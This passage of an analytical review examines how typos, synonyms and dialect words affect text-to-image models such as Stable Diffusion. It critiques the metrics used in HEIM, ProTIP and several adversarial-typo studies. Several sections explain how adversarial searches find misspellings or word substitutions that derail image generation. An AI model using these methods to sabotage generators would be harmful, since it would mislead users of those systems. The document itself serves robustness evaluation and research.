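The paper's typos look more severe than HEIM's. In its examples, each kind of character error changes two of eight words. "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" becomes "An orange metal bowk strainer filled witj apples" when neighbouring keys replace the correct ones, and "An orange metal towl strainer fillet with apples" when random letters do. HEIM misspells at most one word in ten on average, and uses familiar misspellings.

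To keep the meaning constant, the program used a language model to compare each changed caption with the original. If the two were not similar enough, it tried again, up to 100 times, and discarded the caption if every attempt failed. Ten volunteers also checked 5,000 image-caption pairs each and judged that 99% still belonged together. This is weaker evidence of constant meaning than it seems, because the pairs included distorted photographs with unchanged captions, and a caption can still belong with a photograph after some of the caption's details have changed.

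For the generated images, Qiu and colleagues devised a measure called the Missing Object Rate. An object detector looks for the objects that COCO's labels list for the original photograph. If it finds $N_{GT}$ objects in the images from the original captions and $N_P$ in those from the perturbed captions, the rate is

$$\text{MOR} = \frac{N_P - N_{GT}}{N_{GT}}.$$

Despite the name, a negative value means that objects are missing. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for Stable Diffusion with 16 images per caption. The detector counts an object only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and the paper reports results for two thresholds.

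| Perturbation | MOR, threshold 0.7 | MOR, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter replaced | −11.72 | −5.02 |
| Letters swapped | −11.59 | −2.01 |
| Neighbouring key | −11.53 | −4.95 |
| Letter deleted | −10.86 | −2.03 |
| Letter inserted | −6.96 | −1.65 |
| Look-alike character | −4.29 | −1.76 |
| Synonym | −6.88 | −0.62 |
| Words swapped | −6.66 | −0.90 |
| More formal style | −0.16 | +0.50 |
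| Active voice | +0.76 | +0.26 |

A strength of this experiment is that it compares typos with rephrased sentences. Making the caption more formal or putting it in the active voice hardly changed the number of objects, so the losses from typos are not simply the effect of any rewording. Synonyms did more damage than look-alike characters at the stricter threshold, which suggests that replacing a word can be as risky as misspelling it. However, the paper's example of a synonym, "alloy" for "metal", slightly changes the meaning.

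The size of the loss depends heavily on the detector's threshold. With swapped letters, Stable Diffusion lost almost 12% of the objects at the stricter threshold but only 2% at the looser one. Some of the lost objects may therefore still be present but harder to recognize. The rate is also a net figure, so an object lost in one image and one gained in another cancel out.

Qiu and colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how different two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts, with lower values being better. With 16 images per caption, neighbouring-key typos raised Stable Diffusion's FID by 83%, and putting captions in the active voice raised it by 9%. GLIDE's FID rose by 44% with the typos and 1% with the active voice. These percentages support the ranking of the perturbations but are a poor measure of how much damage each one does,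 because FID depends on the number of images. With only four images per caption, the same typos raised Stable Diffusion's FID by 44%. FID also doesn't measure whether an image matches its text.

Another of the five tasks suggests that typos cause problems before any image is generated. Qiu and colleagues had a CLIP model match captions with photographs from Flickr30K, another captioned collection. They summed six success rates, for a maximum score of 600. CLIP scored 533.7 with the original captions, 531.7 with formal ones and 431.8 with neighbouring-key typos. The task used no diffusion model, so the drop came from how CLIP handled the misspelled text.

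### How far the two results conflict

Both experiments include Stable Diffusion, so the choice of models doesn't explain why one team calls its models robust and the other does not. The typos and the measures differ, and the results may be fairly close on a common scale. If each caption names one object and losing it lowers the rating from 4 to 2, then losing 11.7% of the objects lowers the average rating by 0.23 points, only slightly more than the largest drop in HEIM. This rough calculation assumes the size of the penalty, but it shows that losing roughly one object in nine could look minor on HEIM's scale.

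HEIM therefore supports only the conclusion that common misspellings, in at most one word in ten, had little or no effect on average alignment. It doesn't establish how often a misspelling ruins an image. The results of Qiu and colleagues suggest that denser and less familiar typos remove a noticeable share of objects, at least in Stable Diffusion.

Both experiments tested image generators from 2023 or earlier, and neither included newer ones such as Flux.1 or Qwen-Image. Lee and colleagues list 23 of their 26 systems as openly available, which makes the tests easier to repeat. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is still used in research, including in Zeng and colleagues' 2026 experiments. It is also the example model in Stanford CRFM's documentation for the benchmark, *HEIM (Text-to-image Model Evaluation)*. According to the same page, its instructions do not currently reproduce the full set of HEIM results.

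## Searching for the typo that does most damage

HEIM's average ratings fell by at most 0.2 points, but a few typos can ruin the picture even when the average drop is small. Gao and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such typos in Stable Diffusion prompts, considering only ordinary typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings.

### What the program maximises

For a prompt $c$, the program looks for a changed prompt $c'$ that solves

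$$\max_{c'} \; D\big(p(x|c')\,\|\,p(x|c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(c, c') \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $p(x|c)$ is the distribution of images for the prompt, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, $d$ is the edit distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the edit budget. Without a budget, the program could replace the whole prompt with a different one.

The program estimates $D$ from a set of images for each prompt. Gao and colleagues used two main estimates. One is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a function $k$ that scores how alike two images are. If $x$ and $x'$ are images from the changed prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are images from the original, then

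$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The value is large when images from the same wording resemble each other more than they resemble images from the other wording. In the invented bicycle example, images from the correctly spelled prompt were 0.48 apart on average, those from the misspelled prompt were 0.50 apart, and images from different prompts were 0.62 apart. If similarity is one minus distance, the formula gives $0.52 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.38 = 0.26$, which is twice that example's gap of 0.13.

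The other estimate comes from the two-sample t-test. It requires a number for each image, such as a similarity score, and divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/N + s_b^2/N}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the standard deviations, and $N$ the number of images per prompt. Suppose a typo lowers the average score by two points and $N$ is 15. If the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of two points, $t$ is 2.7. If they have a standard deviation of six points, $t$ is only 0.9.

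The choice of estimate can affect which typo the program selects. A typo that ruins a third of the images and leaves the rest intact increases the spread of the scores, which lowers $t$. The t-test version therefore favours typos that do similar damage to every image. MMD can also detect changes that don't affect the average, such as more varied images, if $k$ is sensitive to them.

### How the search works

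The program first ranks the words by importance. It removes each word in turn, generates images from the remaining words, and measures how much they differ from the original images. In "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", removing "ball" would probably change the images far more than removing "a". The program then tries five misspellings of each important word and keeps the one with the largest $D$.

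The search requires many images. The ball prompt has ten words, so the program needs one set of images for the original prompt, ten for the removals and five for the candidate errors in the first word. At 15 images per set, that makes 240 images, and testing errors in each further word adds 75. But the search doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it can also run on a commercial system that only returns images.

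The search may miss the worst typo because it tries only five misspellings, and the word whose removal matters most isn't necessarily the one most sensitive to a misspelling. The value of $D$ it reports for the winning typo will usually be too high, because the program picks the highest of several noisy measurements and part of the winner's lead is luck. A fair estimate requires measuring $D$ again on new images.

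### Results on Stable Diffusion

Gao and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 100 prompts from each of four sources: ChatGPT, DiffusionDB, LAION-COCO (web images with machine-written captions) and the SBU Corpus (photographs captioned by the people who posted them). Typos in the ChatGPT-written prompts lowered the average CLIPScore from 27.61 to 23.21. The mean edit distance was 2.92, or about three wrong letters per prompt.

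*CAHS-Attack* (2025) describes a search that moves prompts much further from the originals than the typos did. It lowered the score on short prompts from 27.9 to 14.9 on the same scale, and CLIP's text vectors for the original and changed prompts had a similarity of only 0.185. If images that score about 15 have little to do with the prompt, the 4.4-point fall caused by typos took Stable Diffusion's score roughly a third of the way to that level. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and, like HEIM's averages, it doesn't show how the damage was spread over the images.

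People also judged the images, and by their ratings 84% of the typos succeeded. The calculation behind this figure is unusual. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues counted how many images from the original wording matched the original text, and how many from the misspelled wording did. The typo succeeded if its count was lower. If its count was *higher*, they left the prompt out of the calculation altogether:

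$$\text{success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{worse}}}{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{better}}}.$$

Suppose 67 of 100 prompts get worse, 13 stay the same and 20 get better. The success rate leaves out the 20 that got better, so it is 67 out of 80, or 84%, although only 67% of the typos did any harm.

The formula can even give a high rate for typos that have no effect. Suppose each wording gets 15 images with different seeds, and every image has a 90% chance of matching the text. The misspelled wording then does worse for 37.5% of prompts, better for 37.5%, and equally well for 25%, so the success rate is $37.5 / 62.5 = 60\%$. If each image has only a 50% chance of matching, ties are rarer and the rate is 75%. If both wordings use the same seeds, however, a typo with no effect gives identical images and a rate of zero. The rate is also a poor measure of severity, because a typo counts as a success even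 if it produces just one fewer matching image.

The fall in CLIPScore is better evidence than the 84% that the searched typos did harm, because the average change would be close to zero if the typos did nothing. The 84% shouldn't be read as the share of prompts for which Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing.

### Typos made at random and by hand

Measuring how much the search contributes requires comparing its typos with others of the same kind. Gao and colleagues included a random baseline, and the searched typos gave lower CLIPScores than the random ones, so the search did find more harmful errors than chance. But the random baseline appears only in a graph of CLIPScores, not in the human ratings. It matters more for the human ratings, because their success rate can be high even for harmless typos.

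An appendix to the paper reports that Gao and colleagues misspelled important words by hand, rather than words like "on" or "under", and that Stable Diffusion still drew the right thing in many cases.

This means that an attacker can't rely on simply misspelling an important word, and that searching over candidates is worth the computation. It is also reassuring for ordinary users, whose typos are more like these hand-made edits than the winner of a search and may well fall on less important words. In a ten-word prompt, a typo in a randomly chosen word has a one in ten chance of falling on the most important word. However, we can't estimate how often typos do harm from hand-picked examples, because that requires a random sample.

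### Is a "read ball" still a red ball?

Limiting the search to human errors doesn't guarantee that the prompt keeps its meaning, and "read ball" for "red ball" is a borderline case. The meaning arguably survives. The past tense of "read" sounds like "red", a "read ball" makes no sense, and the rest of the prompt mentions green grass and a blue sky, so most people would work out that the writer meant a colour. But they would have to notice and correct the mistake, because the prompt as written no longer specifies the ball's colour. An image of a white ball would not be what the user meant, but it wouldn't contradict the prompt. A white ball would be a clearer mistake for "rde ball", since "rde" has no other meaning.

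*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, under which an edit may not create a new English word. This would exclude both "read ball" and "red bell". The rule comes from Chanakya and colleagues (2024), who found that when changing one character turns a word into another word, the model draws the object the new word names.

Typos that spell another real word matter more in a search than among random typos, because a program that looks for the largest change in the images will tend to choose real words when it can. The word "ball" has four letters, so there are 100 ways to replace one of them with a different letter. At least 15 of these give another English word, such as "bell", "bull" or "wall". A single random replacement gives a real word only about 15% of the time, but a program that draws five of the 100 at random has a 56% chance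 of including at least one. If "bull" is among the five, the program is likely to choose it, because it would probably give a very different picture from "ball". Real words can therefore make up a large share of searched typos even when they are a small share of all typos, at least for short words, since longer words have fewer real words one letter away.

The stricter rule has a drawback too, because it excludes errors that people do make and a spelling checker won't flag, such as "read" for "red". Leaving them out gives a cleaner measure of the model's mistakes but an incomplete picture of what happens to users. Reporting typos that form real words separately from those that don't would solve the problem.

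### Is the text encoder to blame?

Gao and colleagues argue that their method affects the whole diffusion process and doesn't just exploit the text encoder. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023), by contrast, traces the weakness of text-to-image models to their text encoders. Its search for damaging prompts used only the encoder and generated no images.

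Gao and colleagues argue that if the encoder were solely responsible, damage to the images would closely follow the change in the encoder's output. They fitted straight lines to the relationship between the two and took the weak trend as a sign that something else also contributes. But the slopes they report include 0.21 and 0.46, which differ by 0.25, while the paper gives the largest gap between slopes as 0.15. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the slopes are poor support for the claim.

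Correct numbers would not settle the question either. In Stable Diffusion, the text affects the image only through the encoder's vectors, so every effect of a typo starts in the encoder. The image network receives 77 of these vectors and may react more to a small change in one direction than to a large change in another. A similarity score reduces the difference between two prompts to one number, so we should expect a weak overall trend even if the encoder is the source of the trouble.

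Experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a search can find damaging typos using only the text encoder. Their search looks for the edit that makes the encoder's vector for the changed caption least similar to its vector for the original. It tests possible positions in the caption, keeps the 20 most promising, and tries different characters there. Because it never generates an image, it can test far more candidates than Gao and colleagues' program. They applied it to SDXL, which has two text encoders, and lowered the average similarity across both. With two character edits per caption, SDXL produced completely different pictures for two of the first five captions in MS-COCO's validation set. Retraining only the encoders reduced the damage.

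These edits are small but less realistic than those of Gao and colleagues, because the program may insert or substitute any character in its alphabet, including ones that nobody would type by accident. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the damage from typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes to weak text encoders.

### Searching for words instead of typos

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, report even higher success rates, but their program replaces or adds whole words. For each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used a short prompt of the form "A photo of a bat" and a long one, written by ChatGPT, that describes the object in a sentence or more. The program cannot change the name of the object, and it succeeds if a CLIP classifier no longer assigns the image to the right category.

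Unlike Gao and colleagues' program, this one needs access to the inside of the model. It uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in a number would affect the result. Words aren't numbers that can change by small amounts, so the program starts with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. For each position in the prompt, word $i$ gets the weight

$$\frac{\exp\big((\omega_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

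where $\omega_i$ is a score that the program adjusts, $g_i$ is random noise that makes it explore, and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. As $\tau$ approaches zero, one word gets almost all the weight. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the program draws up to 100 candidate prompts from the result.

Du and colleagues compared this with random changes. Text similarity measures how close CLIP's vectors for the original and changed prompts are, where 1 means identical.

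| Prompts | Change | Success rate | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Optimised | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Optimised | 81.2% | 0.84 |

On short prompts, optimisation beats random changes by only 12 percentage points. Most of the 91.1% therefore reflects how easily any added or different word disturbs a short prompt. The advantage is much larger on long prompts, but the random changes there were also smaller (text similarity 0.94).

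Many of the changed prompts describe a different picture. Du and colleagues count it as a success when "a photo of a bat" becomes "a photo of a bat and a ball" and the picture shows a baseball bat instead of the animal. Most human illustrators would make the same choice. Other short prompts gain a second object, as in "a photo of a weasel and a elephant", and a classifier that can name only one category may pick the elephant even if the weasel is there. In the long prompts, "duck" became "duck shark", and a mountain with "steep slopes and a peak" became one with "steep slopes and a peafowl". Stable Diffusion drew the peafowl and left out the mountain. That is a failure, since the prompt still begins with "A large mountain", but "peafowl" is not a plausible typo for "peak".

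Du and colleagues tried to limit such changes with two constraints, one that favours fluent text and one that favours similar meaning. Together, the constraints lowered the success rate on long prompts from 91.3% to 81.2% and raised the text similarity from 0.37 to 0.84. The fluency constraint accounted for most of both changes, since it gave 81.7% and 0.79 on its own. However, a fluent prompt can still describe something else, as the duck shark shows.

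Some of the reported successes may be images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Du and colleagues give no failure rate for the unchanged prompts, and CLIP classifiers make mistakes even on real photographs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested one that recognized 76.4% of the photographs in ImageNet.

*CAHS-Attack* also tested Du and colleagues' method and measured the result with CLIPScore. The score fell from 27.9 to 26.9 on short prompts but rose from 31.8 to 33.1 on long ones. Gao and colleagues' typos lowered the score by 4.4 points, so by this measure they did more damage than Du and colleagues' optimised words, which had a 91.1% success rate. The prompts weren't the same, and a weasel may still raise CLIPScore when it shares the picture with an elephant. Still, the contrast shows that an attack's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

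### Worst-case and everyday harm

Suppose $h(c')$ is the harm that a misspelled prompt does, and $q(c')$ is the probability that a user makes that particular error. Searches try to find the worst case, $\max h(c')$. The average harm to users is

$$\sum_{c'} q(c')\,h(c').$$

The worst case does not depend on the probability $q$, so an error that one user in a million makes counts as much as one that everybody makes, as long as the rules of the search allow it. Zhang and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, noting that earlier work on typos had measured only the maximised loss and not the effect of random errors.

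A search can find a damaging typo for most prompts even when most typos are harmless. If 10% of the plausible typos in a prompt ruin the image and the rest do nothing, a user who makes one typo at random has a 10% chance of a ruined image. A program that tests five typos in each of three words has 15 attempts, and its chance of finding at least one that ruins the image is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%. If only 1% of typos ruin the image, the user's risk is 1% and the program's chance of success is still 14%. This calculation treats typos as independent, which real ones aren't, since typos in some words are more likely to ruin the image than typos in others. But it explains how Gao and colleagues' results can be true of the same model for which HEIM found almost no average drop.

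The worst case matters most when someone is trying to cause it, because an attacker can run a search and needs only one prompt that works. In *RT2I-Bench*, Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such attacks on state-of-the-art image generators, and the most effective ones succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models. They also collected 1,439 prompts that produce mismatched or attacker-chosen images across a wide range of systems. Newer generators are therefore still vulnerable to carefully constructed prompts, but these success rates don't measure how the same generators handle accidental typos.

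## How often a random typo changes the images

Zhang and colleagues used a method called ProTIP to estimate how often users' typos will spoil an image, which searches for the worst typo don't measure. ProTIP makes random typos in a prompt and tests each one for damage. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and to SDXL Turbo, using captions from MS-COCO as prompts.

### Probabilistic robustness

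ProTIP estimates a prompt's probabilistic robustness, which is the share of random typos that leave its images unchanged. For a prompt $c$, the definition is

$$R(c) = \sum_{c'\,:\; s(T(c),\,T(c'))\, \ge\, \gamma} I\big[\,p(x|c') = p(x|c)\,\big]\; q(c').$$

Here $c'$ is a misspelled version of the prompt, and $q(c')$ is the probability that the random procedure produces it. $I$ is 1 if the original and misspelled prompts produce the same distribution of images and 0 otherwise. $T$ is CLIP's text encoder, and $s$ is the similarity of two text vectors, such as their cosine. The sum covers only misspelled prompts whose similarity to the original is at least $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues assume that these preserve the meaning. The probabilities of these prompts add up to one.

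If $R(c)$ is 0.9, nine in ten random typos leave the images unchanged. If the harm $h$ is 1 for any change and 0 for none, $R(c)$ is one minus the average harm $\sum q(c')\,h(c')$. A typo that slightly alters the images therefore counts as much as one that removes the main object.

### Testing a single typo

The program first misspells a set share of the words, 10% in most of the experiments. It chooses at random among five kinds of error:

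| Error | Example from "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass" |
|---|---|
| Insert a letter | white daog |
| Replace a letter | rad ball |
| Swap two letters | green garss |
| Delete a letter | red bll |
| Hit a neighbouring key | whote dog |

These typos are a harder test than HEIM's common misspellings, because ProTIP puts at least one random error in every prompt it tests.

If a typo passes the similarity filter, the program generates images from the misspelled prompt and calculates each image's CLIPScore against the *correct* prompt. It then compares these scores with those of images generated from the correct prompt. The test is one-sided, so a typo fails only if its images score significantly lower.

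The program doesn't need many images to identify a clearly harmful or harmless typo, so it generates them in up to five stages and runs the test after each. Five separate tests at the usual 5% level would give too many false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues allow a 1.5% risk of a false alarm at the first stage and 5% in total by the last. The table gives the resulting rules, with the drop in average CLIPScore measured in standard deviations of the scores.

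| Stage | Images per prompt so far | Typo fails if the drop is at least | Typo passes if the drop is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

At the first stage, a typo passes only if its images score slightly *higher* than those from the correct prompt. If the result falls between the two limits, the program generates another batch.

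### From tested typos to a lower bound

A prompt can have a huge number of possible typos, so the program tests a random sample and calculates how far the result could be from the true share. Hoeffding's inequality provides a simple bound. If the researcher fixes the number of typos $n$ in advance and a share $\hat\mu$ of them pass, then with confidence $1-\sigma$

$$R \ge \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\sigma)}{2n}}.$$

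Suppose 90 of 100 random typos pass. For 95% confidence, $\sigma$ is 0.05 and the lower bound on $R$ is $0.9 - \sqrt{\ln 20 / 200} = 0.78$. A two-sided version, which also limits how high $R$ could be, gives a lower bound of 0.76.

The required number of typos depends on the unknown value of $R$, so it is hard to choose in advance. ProTIP instead recalculates the bound after every typo and stops when it reaches a target (0.8 in the experiments). Hoeffding's inequality isn't valid for this, because its 5% risk of error applies to one calculation at a fixed time. A program that checks after every typo can stop when the results happen to look best. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 random sequences in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, and about 25% crossed the Hoeffding limit within the first 100,000 steps. They also proved that with enough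 steps, a sequence can be certain to cross it.

Their solution is a wider margin that holds at all times at once. ProTIP uses it in the form

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\sigma)}{n}}.$$

None of the 1,000 simulated sequences crossed the limit set by the adaptive bound, but this bound gives a weaker conclusion from the same data. With 90 passes out of 100, the margin is 0.24, so the lower bound is only 0.66. Raising the lower bound to 0.78 at the same pass rate would take about 400 typos.

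The numbers Zhang and colleagues report don't fit this formula. They write that one prompt needed only 70 to 100 typos to reach the target of 0.8, and in another example ProTIP stopped after 78. But even if every typo passes, the formula requires 146 typos at 95% confidence and at least 103 at any confidence level. The likely cause is that some of the derivations in ProTIP's supplement treat "log" as base 10, while the bound requires natural logarithms, as *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) also makes clear. With base-10 logarithms, the margin shrinks by a third and 62 passes in a row are enough. Zhao and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this narrower margin, so ProTIP's stated confidence levels are unreliable. The error doesn't affect the share of tested typos that passed.

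ProTIP reports a "fail" whenever the bound is still below 0.8 after the maximum number of typos. This can happen even if the true share is above 0.8, so a prompt that fails isn't necessarily fragile.

### Results for three models

For 36 randomly selected prompts, Zhang and colleagues report how many typos passed or failed at each of the first four stages. They don't report results for the typos that reached the fifth stage, but the total of about 400 typos per prompt limits what share could have passed. The table shows the sums of their averages.

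| Model | Words misspelled | Failed by stage 4 | Passed by stage 4 | Reached stage 5 | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10% | 103 | 266 | 31 | 67–74% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20% | 163 | 206 | 31 | 52–59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10% | 108 | 254 | 38 | 64–73% |
| SDXL Turbo | 10% | 112 | 262 | 26 | 66–72% |

At the lower rate, at least a quarter of the misspelled prompts gave images with detectably lower alignment in each of the three models. This result is much less reassuring than HEIM's, but the two are compatible because ProTIP counts small drops that would hardly change an average rating, and its typos are less familiar.

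Doubling the share of misspelled words had roughly the effect one would expect if each typo acted independently. If one typo is harmless 67% to 74% of the time, two independent typos would both be harmless 44% to 55% of the time. The observed rate was slightly higher, at 52% to 59%.

The results varied widely between prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the lower rate, an average of 47 typos failed at the first stage, with a standard deviation of 32. In the paper's main example prompt, 347 of 400 typos (87%) passed, well above the average. Zhang and colleagues show the estimates for other prompts only in graphs. The average share of typos that passed is below the target of 0.8 in every row of the table, so a prompt that meets the target is better than average.

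For one example prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was less robust than version 1.5. The averages don't clearly confirm this, because the possible ranges for the two versions overlap almost completely.

### Computing cost

Early stopping greatly reduces the number of images needed. In the example with 347 passes, 246 typos passed at the first stage, and 97% of the passes and 68% of the failures came before the last stage. For the average prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the lower rate, the published counts imply about 10,300 images from misspelled prompts, compared with 24,000 if every typo went through all five batches of 12. Across 36 prompts, the totals are about 370,000 and 864,000.

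ProTIP still requires a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues' published code includes example settings with 800 typos per prompt and 50 denoising steps per image. Gao and colleagues' search needs only a few hundred images per prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on RTX 3090 graphics cards but don't give running times. They left out commercial systems such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney because ProTIP needs so many images.

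### What it means for a typo to pass

The definition requires identical image distributions, but almost any change to the text vectors alters the distribution at least slightly, so taken literally it would give most prompts a robustness near zero. The test, however, only detects whether CLIPScores fell. A typo can change the style of the images, or make them all alike, and still pass if the images match the prompt as well as before.

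A typo may also pass because the program generated too few images to detect its effect. Zhang and colleagues designed the test to have a 70% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation. If every typo caused exactly that drop, 30% would still pass, and ProTIP would report a robustness of about 0.3 instead of 0. False alarms lower the reported robustness. If no typo did any harm, up to 5% would still fail.

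Occasional failures are particularly easy to miss. Suppose a prompt's CLIPScores have a standard deviation of two points, and a typo ruins one image in ten, lowering its score by ten points. The average falls by one point, but the ruined images also increase the spread of the scores, so the drop is only about a third of a standard deviation. That is below the final threshold of 0.39, so the typo would probably go undetected.

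Measuring the drop in standard deviations also makes models harder to compare. The same loss is easier to detect in a model whose scores vary less between seeds, so a model could appear robust simply because its scores vary widely. SDXL Turbo's images can be very similar across seeds, which may partly explain why more of its typos failed at the first stage (64, compared with 47 for Stable Diffusion 1.5).

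The main example suggests another problem. Of the 400 typos, 246 produced images that scored higher than those from the correct prompt, as the first stage required. Only about 177 would be expected to if typos had no effect and each comparison used new images of both prompts. Typos are unlikely to improve the images this often. A simpler explanation is that the program compared every typo with the same few images from the correct prompt, which happened to score low.

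If so, the 400 results all contain the same error, and testing more typos can't remove it. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this error, because it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of typos. Generating several hundred images from the correct prompt before testing any typos would remedy this, and would add little to the 10,300 images that an average prompt already requires.

### CLIP as both filter and judge

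These experiments use CLIP's text encoder to guide Stable Diffusion, to determine which typos preserve the meaning, and to compute the text vector for the CLIPScore. In the published settings, the CLIP model used for scoring is closely related to the one that provides Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder.

The filter is the most serious concern because it may reject the typos that do the most damage. Suppose 30 of 100 typos are harmful, and the filter rejects 20, including 15 harmful ones. Then 15 of the remaining 80 are harmful, so the measured failure rate is 19% instead of 30%.

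People can easily read some of the typos that confuse CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for small edits that move the encoder's vector as far as possible, and one result began "A big burly griezly bear". A filter based on the same encoder is likely to reject such edits. It can also wrongly accept a typo that changes the meaning, such as "a red bell", if its CLIP vector is close enough to the original prompt's. When the model then correctly draws a bell, the lower CLIPScore counts against the model.

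The scoring is less circular than the filter because it doesn't use the misspelled text. However, it can still miss damage from a typo if the generator and CLIPScore share a weakness, such as poor handling of how the parts of a scene relate.

Zhang and colleagues defend CLIPScore by arguing that it correlates highly with human judgement, that other robustness studies use it, and that researchers can replace it without changing the rest of ProTIP. The claim about human judgement is weak, since Lee and colleagues found that CLIPScore had a correlation of only 0.42 with human ratings of generated images. They are right that it can be replaced. Researchers could grade the images with VQAScore instead, and people could check a sample of the typos that the filter rejected. If many rejected typos preserve the meaning for human readers, the published robustness figures are probably too high.

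### Spelling correction

Zhang and colleagues also used ProTIP to compare three programs that correct the prompt before the image model receives it: Autocorrect and Pyspellchecker, which fix spelling, and Gramformer, which also corrects grammar. Autocorrect gave the best overall results across the 36 prompts. On one example prompt, all three raised the estimated robustness. The paper reports the comparison only in graphs, without the values, so readers can rank the programs but can't tell precisely how much they help.

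Suppose 70% of typos pass without correction, and a program restores the original wording for 80% of all typos and leaves the rest alone. A restored prompt is identical to the original, so it fails only through a false alarm, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the uncorrected typos still pass 70% of the time, correction raises the overall pass rate to at least $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.90$. Even a perfect corrector might score only 0.95 because of false alarms.

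Spelling correctors also make mistakes. "Red bll" could become "red ball", "red bell" or "red bill", and a wrong choice turns a harmless-looking typo into a word that the model will draw. A corrector that checks only for unknown words will miss the typo in "rad ball", because "rad" is in the dictionary. It may also change an unusual name that the user spelled correctly. ProTIP's comparison covers prompts with deliberate typos, so it doesn't measure the damage correctors do to correctly spelled prompts.

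### Later work

The share of harmless typos depends on which typos people make. Suppose 90% of letter swaps are harmless but only 60% of letter replacements are. An equal mixture gives a robustness of 75%, while four swaps for every replacement give 84%. ProTIP chooses at random among five kinds of error, so its mixture may not match the typos people make.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, address this problem with a more cautious measure. Instead of assuming one distribution of perturbations, they take the lowest robustness over a whole set of plausible distributions:

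$$R_{\min}(c) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{P}} R_q(c),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set and $R_q$ is the robustness under the distribution $q$. In the example with two kinds of error, if swaps make up at least half of all typos, the lowest value is 75%. If $\mathcal{P}$ includes every possible distribution, all the probability can fall on the single worst typo, and the measure becomes the worst case that searches look for. Wang and colleagues tested their measure only on image classifiers, with numerical noise added to the pictures. Applying it to typos would require a set of realistic typing habits.

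Another extension would measure how much harm typos do. In the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025), ProTIP's senior author, describes alternatives to the simple share, including conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. For typos, this could be the average fall in alignment caused by the most harmful 10%. It would distinguish a prompt whose typos all lower alignment slightly from one where a few typos remove the main object. Zhao lists ProTIP as the only study to measure probabilistic robustness in a text-to-image model and notes that the field has no standard benchmark.

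Work on newer generators has used simpler measures. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compares CLIPScores before and after various changes to the prompt, using the formula

$$\left(1 - \frac{|\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}} - \text{CLIPScore}_{\text{perturbed}}|}{\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

Of the models tested, Kolors had the highest score and Playground v2.5 the lowest. The formula measures the size of the change, not how often a change does harm, and it penalizes improvements as much as losses. It also makes serious damage look small. The typos that Gao and colleagues found by search lowered Stable Diffusion's average CLIPScore from 27.61 to 23.21, but the model would still have scored 84% on this scale.

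## Regional words for common things: the DialectGen benchmark

A correctly spelled prompt can still produce the wrong image. In Indian English, for example, an eggplant is called a brinjal, and some generators that draw eggplants well fail when the prompt uses the Indian word. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) measured how much alignment falls when a dialect word replaces a standard word with the same meaning. They tested 12 image generators and five video generators, and found much larger drops than HEIM did with typos.

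### Building and checking the pairs

The benchmark compares Standard American English with British, African American, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,126 dialect words from dictionaries. They removed potentially derogatory words and words with no standard equivalent, and matched each remaining word to a standard one. For example, they matched the African American word "kicks" to "sneakers", the British "loo" to "bathroom" and the Singaporean "sotong" to "squid".

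The language model GPT-4o then wrote prompts in which the standard word names the main object, its action or a prominent feature. Each prompt is paired with a copy that uses the dialect word instead. Concise prompts, such as "brand new kicks", generally have at most six words, while detailed prompts, such as "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white kicks", generally have at least nine.

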